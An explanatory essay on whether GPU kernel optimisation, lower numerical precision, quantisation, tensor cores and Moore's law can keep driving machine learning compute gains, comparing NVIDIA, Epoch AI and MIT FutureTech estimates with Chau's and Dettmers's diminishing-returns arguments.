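# Are the past drivers of machine learning progress running out? GPU kernel optimisation, numerical precision, quantisation and Moore's law

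## How chips, number formats and software set the speed of machine learning

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a person wrote. Most of the well-known systems, from image classifiers to chatbots, are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has many billions of parameters. The arithmetic has become far cheaper over the past fifteen years or so. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

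A fall like that has several separate causes. Chips got denser, engineers used fewer bits for each number, programmers wrote better low-level code, and researchers found training methods that need less arithmetic. People disagree about how much more progress each of these can bring, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how each change affects the work a chip does.

### Why the work is mostly matrix multiplication

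A layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. NVIDIA, whose chips do most of this work, illustrates this with a tiny layer that has four inputs and eight outputs. Every input connects to every output, so there are 32 connections, each with its own parameter, called a weight. To calculate one output, the computer multiplies the four inputs by their weights and adds the products. All eight outputs take 32 multiplications and about 32 additions, or about 64 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The calculation multiplies a vector of inputs by a four-by-eight matrix of weights. If many examples go through the layer together, as a *batch*, the inputs form a matrix too.

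*All About Rooflines* (2025), a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". Networks contain other steps, such as setting negative values to zero, but these involve little arithmetic.

*Inference* means running a finished model to get answers. A language model processes text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. *Training*, which fits the parameters to data, takes three times as much computation. After the forward calculation, the computer must also work out how the error depends on each parameter, and how it depends on each layer's inputs so that earlier layers can adjust too. This takes two more matrix multiplications of the same size, for a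 total of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, as How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives.

The rule ignores attention, the part of a language model that compares tokens with one another. In a large model, attention takes as much computation as everything else combined once the text reaches about 64,000 tokens. The rule works well for rough estimates on shorter texts. A model with ten billion parameters needs 20 billion FLOP to process a token and 60 billion to learn from one. In slides for the Hot Chips conference, Shazeer (2025) calculated that training a model with a hundred billion parameters on a hundred billion tokens in one week takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, which called for a supercomputer.

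### GPUs, kernels and tensor cores

The 32 multiplications in the small layer are independent of one another, so a machine with 32 multipliers could do them all at once. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is faster than an ordinary processor (CPU) at this kind of parallel work. According to NVIDIA's programming guide, a CPU runs a few tens of threads (sequences of instructions) in parallel, while a GPU runs thousands, though each runs more slowly. GPU designers use a larger share of their transistors for arithmetic units, and a smaller share for caches and control circuits, than CPU designers do.

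GPUs began as hardware for 3D graphics. In 2006 NVIDIA introduced CUDA, which lets programmers write other kinds of program for them. The unit of such a program is the *kernel*, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CUDA* defines as a function that the CPU calls and the GPU executes. A typical beginner's kernel adds two lists of numbers. In the version in TU Berlin's *CUDA Programming Model (Conceptual)*, each thread uses its own number to find the pair of entries it should add. Threads are grouped in blocks of 256, so two lists of 10,000 entries take 40 blocks. Many people who train networks never write a kernel, and instead call libraries such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS and cuDNN, which contain code tuned for each generation of chip.

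Since 2017 NVIDIA has also built *tensor cores* into its GPUs, circuits that multiply small matrices and add the result to another. The original version did 64 multiply-adds per tick of the chip's clock, enough to multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third, while an ordinary GPU core does one (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The peak speed on a data sheet is essentially the number of operations these units can do per second. NVIDIA's A100 has 108 processor blocks, each of which does 1,024 multiply-adds on 16-bit numbers per tick. At 1.41 billion ticks per second, and counting each multiply-add as two operations, that gives 312 trillion FLOP/s, the figure in NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*.

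The number of arithmetic units that fit on a chip depends on its *process node*, the generation of manufacturing technology used to make it. NVIDIA's data-centre chips have gone from a 90 nm node to TSMC's 4NP, and node names no longer measure a physical length. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, at the lowest cost per transistor, doubles about every two years. If a new node puts twice as many transistors on a silicon wafer and the wafer costs the same as before, the cost per transistor halves. But if the wafer also costs twice as much, the cost per transistor stays the same even though the chips are denser.

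### Precision and quantisation

A *number format* is a way of storing a number in a fixed number of bits. FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats with 32, 16, eight and four bits, while INT8 stores whole numbers in eight bits. Formats with fewer bits are less precise, and a four-bit format can represent only 16 values. But the circuits for shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on the same silicon. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a survey from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, compared chips' speed in each format with the same chips' speed in FP32. On average, they were about 8 times as fast in FP16 on tensor cores and 13 times as fast in INT8. Part of this gain came from the tensor cores themselves. On NVIDIA's H100, using tensor cores for both formats, switching from FP16 to INT8 doubles the speed from about 990 to 1,980 trillion operations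 per second.

*Precision* here means the format in which the chip does its arithmetic. *Quantisation* means converting a model's numbers from a higher-precision format to a lower one. For example, dividing a weight of 0.4371 by a scale factor of 0.01 and rounding gives 44, which fits in INT8. Multiplying back gives 0.44, an error of 0.0029. Block-scaled formats store one scale factor for a whole group of numbers. Quantisation and low-precision arithmetic often go together, but an engineer can quantise the weights to eight bits and still do every multiplication in 16, converting each weight back before the arithmetic. The weights then take up half the memory, but the arithmetic is no faster.

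### Memory bandwidth and utilisation

Storing a model's weights in fewer bits can make it faster even if the arithmetic format stays the same, because speed can be limited by *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which data move between a chip's processor and its memory. An H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second and a peak arithmetic speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format. Suppose a model with ten billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, writes an answer for a single user. For every token, the chip takes 6 milliseconds to read all 20 billion bytes, but only 0.02 milliseconds to perform the 20 billion FLOP. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, so faster ones would make almost no difference. Eight-bit weights cut the reading time to 3 milliseconds, so the answer comes about twice as fast.

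Serving many users together also helps, because the chip can read the weights once for the whole batch. This raises the *arithmetic intensity*, the number of operations per byte moved. For the same layer, NVIDIA gives a figure of 1 FLOP per byte with a batch of one and 315 with a batch of 512. How To Scale Your Model calculates that reading and arithmetic take equal time on an H100 at a batch of roughly 300 tokens. The roofline model generalises this comparison. Training usually runs well above the balance point because it processes thousands of tokens at once, while inference often runs below it.

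*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that a workload achieves. Google introduced a version for whole models, model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which divides the observed throughput by the throughput the system would reach at peak FLOP/s. At 60 billion FLOP per token, an H100 running at its peak would train the ten-billion-parameter model on about 16,500 tokens per second. If it trains on 6,600 tokens per second, its MFU is 40%. Epoch AI gave a range of 20% to 70% for machine-learning training.

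Slow memory is only one reason for the shortfall. Another is that work may not divide evenly among a GPU's processor blocks. In an example from NVIDIA, a GPU with eight blocks receives twelve equal pieces of work. It does eight of them, then does the other four while half the blocks are idle. Utilisation over the two rounds is 75%, even though all the code ran as it should.

### The accounting identity

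All of this fits into one equation:

**effective compute = spending × peak FLOP per dollar × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency**

The first three factors give the number of FLOP that a training run performs. The chapter *Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs* of the DeepMind textbook lists a Google Cloud price of $10.80 an hour for an H100 in February 2025. At the chip's 16-bit peak, that is 3.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. A million dollars at 40% utilisation then buys 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train the ten-billion-parameter model on about 2.2 trillion tokens.

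*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little computation a training method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It is used to convert a number of FLOP into the equivalent number on software from a reference date. In an example from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, one FLOP on 2025 software may achieve as much as ten on 2020 software. At that rate, the million-dollar run is equivalent to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 2020 software.

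Pilz and colleagues write the same chain as two nested functions, in which hardware price-performance converts dollars into operations and algorithmic efficiency converts operations into model performance. The identity replaces these functions with multipliers and makes utilisation a separate factor. Hernandez and Brown (2020) had already used multiplication in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the computation of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain from better algorithms to estimate a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. The 25-fold figure excludes gains from lower precision, higher utilisation and improved kernels, which belong to other factors in the identity.

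| Change | Factor it raises |
|---|---|
| Larger budgets | Spending |
| More transistors per dollar | Peak FLOP per dollar |
| Arithmetic in fewer bits | Peak FLOP per dollar |
| Better kernels | Utilisation |
| Quantised weights, same arithmetic | Utilisation, where memory is the bottleneck |
| Better architectures and training methods | Algorithmic efficiency |

Brian Chau, in a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead classifies kernel work as hardware, though he notes that some researchers would not. A workable test is whether the mathematics changes. FlashAttention is a kernel that computes attention in chunks, keeping a running maximum and a running sum, so it never has to write the full table of token-to-token scores to memory. The result is the same with far less memory traffic, so the gain counts as utilisation. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network,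 changes what the network computes, so its 14-fold cut in the FLOP needed to reach a certain accuracy counts as algorithmic efficiency.

The main danger in using the identity is that its factors are not independent. In the single-user example, doubling the chip's peak arithmetic speed would halve its utilisation, and the user would wait just as long. Lower precision partly avoids this problem because it shrinks the data as well as speeding up the arithmetic. On Google's TPU v5e chip, going from 16 to 8 bits throughout moves the balance point only from a batch of 240 to one of 243. But if too few bits make the model learn worse, algorithmic efficiency falls and some of the gain is lost.

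Algorithmic efficiency is also the least well defined of the four numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that any figure for effective compute depends on the performance measure used. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. If AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, when it had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy, the same method would have given a 30-fold fall. For machine translation, they found a 61-fold fall in only three years.

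### What "diminishing returns" can mean

"Running out" can mean that each step brings a smaller gain, as when one month of kernel work raises utilisation from 20% to 40% and the next raises it only to 50%. It can also mean that the gains stay the same size but each takes more work. Chip density is the classic example. It kept doubling every two years, but Bloom and colleagues, quoted by Hernandez and Brown, found that sustaining this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

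Alternatively, the gains may have a fixed ceiling. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, so a program at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from improving it. Chau makes a similar argument about kernels. He compares code from a general-purpose compiler to a power plant that supplies the public by shining a giant flashlight on solar panels. Removing the flashlight helps enormously, but engineers can do it only once.

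More spending can offset a rising cost per step, at least for a time, but it cannot raise a hard limit. A one-time gain also has a different effect from a recurring one. Suppose that performance per dollar doubles every two years, and that a new number format adds one extra doubling in year 4.

| Year | Steady doubling | With a one-time doubling in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
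| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 16 |
| 8 | 16 | 32 |

The new format permanently doubles performance. But from year 4 on, both columns double every two years, so the new format only brings each later level two years sooner. An analyst who had only the endpoints of the right-hand column would see a 32-fold gain in eight years, infer a doubling every 1.6 years, and overestimate future performance. If the steady doubling ended in year 4, performance would stay at 8.

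A series of one-time gains can look like steady growth as long as new gains keep arriving. Halving numerical precision three times takes it from 32 bits to four, which leaves only two more halvings before it reaches one bit.

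## Where the past gains in chip performance came from

In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, his slides for the Hot Chips conference, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), reported that the inference speed of a single NVIDIA GPU rose a thousandfold in about ten years. The K20X of 2012 performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, and the H100 performs 4,000 trillion. Dally attributed roughly 16× of the gain to number representation, 12.5× to complex instructions, 2.5× to the manufacturing process and 2× to sparsity. Multiplied together, these factors give the full 1,000×.

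By this accounting, better manufacturing alone would have raised the K20X's speed to about 10 trillion operations per second. The rest of the gain came from changes in what the chip computes and how engineers arranged its circuits.

### What the four factors are

The K20X did its arithmetic in FP32, while the H100 figure is for eight-bit numbers. A multiplier circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication, so halving the number of bits cuts the work to about a quarter. Going from 32 bits to eight halves the number of bits twice, which accounts for Dally's 16×. His slides give the energy used as 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 32-bit whole-number multiplication and 0.2 for an eight-bit one.

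That factor is an engineering estimate, though. On data sheets, halving the bits usually only doubles the speed, because a chip also has to move and add numbers, and the resources needed for those steps fall more slowly. A different method would attribute less of the gain to the number format and more to the other factors.

Complex instructions save energy because they do more arithmetic for the same overhead. Before a GPU can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers it applies to. Dally estimates that this uses about 30 picojoules on a 45 nm process. A simple instruction that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds a third uses only 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic, so the overhead uses 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. A tensor core's matrix instruction has the same 30-picojoule overhead but does 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

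| Instruction | Operations | Energy for arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Total per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 15.8 |
| Four-element dot product | 8 | 6 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Matrix multiply-add | 128 | 110 | 30 | 1.1 |

The energy per operation falls about 14-fold from the top row to the bottom, close to Dally's factor of 12.5. Since heat limits how fast a chip can run, using less energy per operation allows more operations per second. But little more can be gained this way. Dally has since estimated the overhead in current GPUs at about 11%, so removing all of it would save only about a tenth of the energy.

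The process factor covers the move from a 28 nm node to a 5 nm one. Dally measured it by performance per watt and found a threefold gain. He would have expected roughly a sevenfold gain between 28 nm and 4 nm if node names were real lengths. The spacing of the metal wires on the chip, which he considers the dimension that matters, shrank by slightly less than a factor of three.

Sparsity means that many of the numbers in a matrix are zero. NVIDIA's GPUs since the A100 can exploit one pattern, structured sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. If four neighbouring weights are 0.6, 0, −0.2 and 0, the chip does two multiplications instead of four. The 4,000 trillion on Dally's chart includes the multiplications the chip skips, so it is twice the H100's eight-bit speed on ordinary, dense matrices.

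Trained networks do not usually have this pattern, so engineers have to create it by *pruning*, which means setting the least important weights to zero. They then usually retrain the network to recover its accuracy. Workloads with dense matrices do not benefit from the feature.

### From 1,000× to 5,000×

Dally updated his account at the National University of Singapore on 20 May 2026 (NUS, 2026). According to the transcript in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he put the gain at 5,000× over twelve years. He now attributed 32× to number representation, 3× to process, 2× to sparsity and 2× to a larger chip. Those four factors multiply to 384×, which leaves 13× for complex instructions, about the same as in 2023.

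The new endpoint is NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which can calculate with four-bit numbers and puts two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package. The B200's peak is 20,000 trillion operations per second, five times the H100's. Changes in Dally's factors account for nearly all of this increase. Using fewer bits contributes 2×, the second die 2× and the manufacturing process 1.2×, which multiply to 4.8×.

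Each of the two dies is as large as the manufacturing equipment can print. Dally said of the doubling from the second die, "we kind of cheated a little bit". The second die makes one "GPU" faster, but it also doubles the silicon and does not by itself make an operation cheaper. *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026), NUS Computing's report on the same event, quotes him on "diminishing returns from semiconductor scaling itself", with more of the gains now coming from architecture.

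The same chips compare differently when the number format is held fixed. The right-hand column below gives their speed in dense FP16 arithmetic. The K20X had no faster 16-bit mode, so the column gives its FP32 speed.

| Chip | Peak on the headline measure (trillion/s) | What the headline figure uses | Dense FP16 (trillion/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 3.94 | FP32 | 3.94 |
| P100 (2016) | 21.2 | FP16 | 21.2 |
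| V100 (2017) | 125 | FP16, tensor cores | 125 |
| A100 (2020) | 1,248 | INT8, sparsity | 312 |
| H100 (2022) | 4,000 | 8 bits, sparsity | 989 |
| B200 (2024) | 20,000 | FP4, sparsity, two dies | 2,500 |

From the V100 to the B200, the headline figure rose 160-fold, while dense FP16 speed rose 20-fold. The remaining factor of eight came from reducing precision from 16 bits to four (4×) and from sparsity (2×). The largest jump in the FP16 column, almost sixfold in a year, came when NVIDIA introduced tensor cores.

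### Huang's law and growth at a fixed precision

NVIDIA's headline figures led to the term "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post by Merritt on NVIDIA's blog, credits *IEEE Spectrum* with the name. The law has no fixed definition. In the version NVIDIA presented in 2024, performance rose a thousandfold in eight years, from 19 trillion FLOP/s on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. That is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

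Del Sozzo and colleagues, at MIT's FutureTech group, object that this compares 16-bit arithmetic at the start with sparse four-bit arithmetic at the end. It also relies on only five GPUs. They collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, mostly from NVIDIA's own documents, and fitted an exponential curve to each specification:

**Y = α·e^(βt)**

Here *t* is the year and β determines the annual growth rate, which is e^β − 1. The doubling time is ln 2 / β. They found that dense FP16 speed grew 62% a year, less than half the 138% of Huang's law. Counting sparsity raises the figure to 73%. Since 138% is still nearly double that, they conclude that mixing formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

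| Specification | Growth per year, all GPUs | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year, top GPU of each year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 speed | 62.3% | 1.43 | 68.7% | 1.32 |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 | 29.8% | 2.66 |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 | 29.6% | 2.68 |
| Release price | 14.8% | 5.03 | 22.7% | 3.39 |
| Rated power | 4.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 8.45 |

FP32 speed doubled every 1.67 years. For their FP16 series, Del Sozzo and colleagues used the FP32 speeds of chips from before 2016, because NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs had no 16-bit circuits until then. This fairly describes the speeds users could get, but the 62% therefore includes one halving of precision as well as the arrival of tensor cores.

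Some of the past gains also came from silicon that NVIDIA reassigned from other uses to machine learning. Scientific computing often needs 64-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP64), but machine learning does not, and NVIDIA's newest GPUs have few circuits for it. In 2025 AMD's best GPU was 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's in FP64. NVIDIA cannot repeat this gain once those circuits are gone.

FP16 speed per dollar grew 41% a year, a doubling about every two years. Speed per watt grew faster, at 55% a year for the top GPUs, because prices rose more quickly than power use. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew only about 8% a year, which means a doubling roughly every nine years. Where memory bandwidth limits inference, that slow rate is the relevant one. (Memory has its own technical limits, separate from those of arithmetic circuits.)

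Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that progress will continue at the rates they measured. They single out lower precision and multi-die packaging as short-term solutions that may soon bring diminishing returns.

### Why Epoch AI finds slower growth

Epoch AI's 2023 survey of 47 machine-learning chips found that FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years and FP32 performance per dollar every 2.1 years. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024), also from Epoch AI, gives the same figure for speed. For 16-bit arithmetic, Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that performance grew by 62% a year, and they report Epoch AI's estimate as 36%. For performance per dollar, their estimate is 41% a year and Epoch AI's is 30%.

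One reason for the gap is that the two datasets cover different chips. Epoch AI's later dataset covers about 170 devices from several makers and weights rarely used chips the same as common ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues included only NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs because most AI work runs on them.

Estimates of growth also depend on how tensor cores are counted. Epoch AI fits separate trends to ordinary and tensor-core arithmetic, so the jump between them does not appear as growth in either trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues join them into one series, arguing that the two kinds of circuit compete for space on the same chip. The jump is large. In 2017, when AMD had no matrix units, its best GPU was 5.1 times slower than NVIDIA's in FP16. AMD added them in 2020, and by 2025 its best chip was 12% faster than NVIDIA's.

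Joining the trends into one series better records what buyers received, but separate trends are safer for forecasting because a company can introduce tensor cores only once.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, instead gives its latest estimate of how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips buys. It estimates that this has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The calculation divides the total performance of the chips sold each quarter by the total spent on them, adjusted for inflation. It covers 24 chips, and those with higher sales count for more.

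Epoch AI compares chips with different number formats by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format. An A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992 in FP16 and 624 × 8 = 4,992 in INT8. A format with half the bits therefore doesn't raise the score if it only doubles the speed.

The 49% estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, but it reflects a jump more than a steady trend. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Twelve quarters of data with one big change of chip generation give little basis for predicting the size of the next jump.

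### Performance per dollar since 2018

Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for his work on quantisation, has argued that GPU performance per dollar stopped improving around 2018. Dense FP16 speed per dollar is a fair test of this claim because it excludes gains from smaller number formats and sparsity.

Epoch AI gives H100 prices of $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Its table of performance per dollar implies prices of about $12,000 for the A100, $37,000 for each GPU in the GB200 and $40,000 for each GPU in the GB300. (The GB200 and GB300 are systems that combine Blackwell GPUs with a CPU, and the calculation uses the speeds of the B200 and B300.)

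The V100 is harder to price because Epoch AI's sales series does not include it. However, Epoch AI says that a GB300 costs about 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted launch price of the P100, the V100's predecessor, which puts the P100 at about $7,200 in 2025 dollars. If the V100 cost at least as much, its performance per dollar is at most the figure in the table.

| Chip | Dense FP16 (trillion FLOP/s) | Price | Billion FLOP/s per dollar |
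|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | at least $7,200 (assumed) | at most 17 |
| A100 | 312 | about $12,000 | 26 |
| H100 in 2023 | 989 | $30,000 | 33 |
| H100 in 2025 | 989 | $26,000 | 38 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | about $37,000 | 67 |
| GB300 | about 2,250 | about $40,000 | about 57 |

Performance per dollar continued to improve after 2018. The GB200 offers nearly four times as much FP16 speed per dollar as the V100 at the V100's assumed price, and more if the V100 cost more. Only the V100's price is adjusted for inflation. Adjusting the others would lower the A100's performance per dollar and make the later improvement look larger.

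Progress does seem to have slowed, however. At Del Sozzo and colleagues' long-run rate of 41% a year, FP16 speed per dollar would have risen 11-fold in the seven years between the V100 and the GB200. The V100 would have had to cost about $20,000 for the actual rise to be that large. At its 2023 price, the H100 offered only about a quarter more FP16 speed per dollar than the A100, which had come out three years earlier.

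The GB300, the newest chip in the table, is about 15% worse than the GB200 on this measure but about a third better on Epoch AI's. The difference comes from FP4. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the B300 is 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, instead of the usual two times, so its score rises even after multiplying by the number of bits. A buyer benefits only if four-bit arithmetic works for the job, which is less certain for training than for inference.

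Some of the gain in the table came from pricing rather than technology. The H100's figure rose from 33 to 38 because its price fell. A GB200 GPU, which has two dies, is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 but costs only 1.4 times the H100's 2025 price, so buyers also benefited from NVIDIA's pricing. NVIDIA's margins are high enough that other chips can look much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times as much. These estimates use what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, which is lower than the price an outside buyer would probably pay.

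### The limits of peak figures and list prices

NVIDIA seldom announces official prices for its top GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis because they could not find reliable prices. Prices also differ in what they include. IntuitionLabs separates the prices of GPU modules and servers from those of whole racks and hourly cloud rental. Someone who compares a bare A100 with a share of a GB200 rack will see a price rise that partly reflects cables, CPUs and cooling.

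Peak speeds are calculated at the chip's boost clock, which a GPU can sustain only for a limited time before it overheats. They also don't reflect software improvements. Dally's slides show that new software made existing A100s up to 2.5 times as fast on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, in two and a half years, while their data-sheet peak stayed the same.

Measured performance can also improve much *more* than peak performance from one generation to the next. The B300's peak FP8 speed is about 2.3 times the H100's, but SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, found that the best GB300 configuration had about 17 times the throughput of the best H100 configuration in FP8, and 32 times when the GB300 used FP4. The firm's benchmark runs large language models, whose speed also depends on memory and on the connections between GPUs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the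 world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long, multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

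## The case that the gains are nearly used up

Two essays make the fullest case that gains like these are running out. One of them, Chau's *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning* (2023), argues that the methods behind the progress follow S-curves, which rise slowly, then steeply, then flatten. Chau thought most of these methods had already stalled or would stall within ten years.

The other essay is by Tim Dettmers, who spent years producing such gains himself. He developed QLoRA, a method for adapting a large model while its weights stay quantised. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) recalls that he left the field in August 2024, partly because he thought quantisation and other efficiency research was hitting diminishing returns. He gives no measurements for this, and the judgement dates from 2024 although he published it in January 2026. But he acted on it, and published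 nothing for about a year as a result. Dettmers (2025) had made the wider argument a month before in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, claiming that GPUs had stopped improving in any way that matters and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do, will never arrive.

### Gains that engineers can make only once

Chau thinks most of the improvement in machine-learning hardware came from reorganising chips for parallel work, and he worries that companies can do this kind of reorganising only once. His case therefore does not depend on the end of Moore's law, and he calls people's heavy emphasis on the law a pet peeve. Dally's accounting, published the same year, also attributes only a small share of the gain to better manufacturing.

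He also thinks kernel work had "exhausted its low-hanging fruit" by 2023. A hand-written kernel, he argues, removes most of the waste in automatically generated code, and after that a senior engineer's version is only slightly faster than a junior's.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum saw no argument for Chau's claim about low-hanging fruit. Another thought Chau had exaggerated the original waste, since modern compilers are good and the number of instructions in a program does not determine how long it runs. The same reader remembered NVIDIA's cuDNN library reaching over 90% of peak speed on some image networks around 2015. If that is right, it supports Chau, because a kernel at 90% of peak can become at most 11% faster. But image networks are only one kind of workload. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, did not exist yet, and engineers later had to write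 new kernels for them.

Dettmers makes a similar argument about chips. He claims that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that chip makers have since added only "one-off features" that exhaust quickly. His list runs as follows:

1. 16-bit numbers
2. tensor cores
3. high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which puts stacks of memory chips beside the processor
4. the Tensor Memory Accelerator, a circuit that copies blocks of data so that the ordinary threads don't have to
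5. eight-bit numbers
6. four-bit numbers

He thinks the list is now complete. Citing his own experiments on number formats and block sizes, he says that chip makers have already adopted the best arrangements, and that any further change would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse.

The argument works well for number formats, whose bit width can be halved only a few more times, and for tensor cores, which have already removed most of the instruction overhead. It works less well for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because memory bandwidth has kept growing from one GPU to the next, and Dettmers himself names better HBM as one of the few improvements still to come.

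His dates are also wrong, at least for NVIDIA's data-centre chips. These had 16-bit arithmetic and tensor cores before the supposed peak, and their dense FP16 speed per dollar has kept rising since. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that a good part of the rise in NVIDIA's headline speed since the V100 came from sparsity and using fewer bits per number, and that NVIDIA cannot repeat most of that gain.

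### Why moving data sets the limit

Dettmers gives a physical reason for expecting no new entries on his list. A computer has to bring information together from different places and then transform it. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed to transform information, but they do much less to reduce those needed to move it, which he says grow with the square of the distance. He gives the example of a processor's L1, L2 and L3 caches. All three use the same memory technology, but L2 and L3 are larger, so their data sit farther from the arithmetic units and take longer to arrive.

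Dettmers says it would be easy to build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations per second, but it would be useless because the memory could not keep up. An H100 has to do about 300 operations for every byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. With the same memory bandwidth, Dettmers's hypothetical chip would have to do about 3 million. Price trends fit his argument, since memory bandwidth per dollar has grown far more slowly than FP16 speed per dollar.

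He does allow for some further progress. Besides better HBM, he expects chiplets (small dies joined in one package) and advanced packaging to raise manufacturing yield and lower costs. He also considers rack design important. A rack is a cabinet of GPUs that work together, and much of the difficulty is in moving key-value caches, the intermediate results a language model keeps for text it has already processed. But he believes such a system has essentially one best design, and that companies will run out of improvements in 2026 or 2027.

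Such gains have probably been large, since the GB300's lead over the H100 in SemiAnalysis's tests was far bigger than its lead in peak speed. If Dettmers is right about racks, inference would lose one of its biggest recent sources of improvement. But he doesn't estimate how far current racks are from the optimum, so the date is a guess.

Some readers of Dettmers's essay thought his limits applied only to today's kind of hardware. In the comments, Dirk Bruere asked about memristors, which he said promise to be orders of magnitude more efficient. These components store a value as an electrical resistance and can multiply by it without moving the weight. Jeff Brower noted that a brain runs on about 40 watts.

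In an earlier comment, posted as tim_dettmers, Dettmers agreed that the brain packs in computation far more densely than any classical computer people will ever design. He argued that silicon built that densely would overheat, and that even with perfect cooling nobody could manufacture it. He said that memory with just a few extra layers had such poor yields at the time that it was barely worth producing. His argument is about manufacturing in silicon, so it leaves open Bruere's question about other materials, though any efficiency they promise would still have to be turned into a working product.

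### Whether new designs can restart progress

When one S-curve flattens, a different design can start another, but Chau doubts that this will happen easily. Engineers write fast kernels for operations that people already use, so a new kind of network starts with slow code and looks worse than it is. This gives researchers a reason to stay with small variations on existing designs.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives the history behind this worry. Most of the algorithms for deep learning existed by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to matrix multiplication. Networks with many layers became practical only after researchers started using GPUs, which were designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats in images, and a year later another paper reported doing the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

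The economics of chip design also favour familiar ideas. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes $30 million to $80 million and two to three years to develop, which pays off only if people use the chip's target application for more than three years. Her example of an idea that suffered is the capsule network, an image classifier meant to cope better with rotated objects, which includes unusual steps that are hard to run on specialised chips. Barham and Isard (2019) argue in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* that software also makes unconventional research harder, because it relies on large, highly tuned kernels.

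This supports Chau's premise better than his conclusion. If hardware has held back good ideas, some may still be untried, and kernels that were easier to write would help people test them. A 2023 reply to Chau made this point and predicted that AI programming assistants could speed up both kernel work and the search for new algorithms. That prediction looks more plausible now. *Retire the Abstractions* (2026), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, reports that AI agents can write an optimised matrix-multiplication kernel almost automatically if given the right prompt, though the group still has to tell them which low-level instructions to use.

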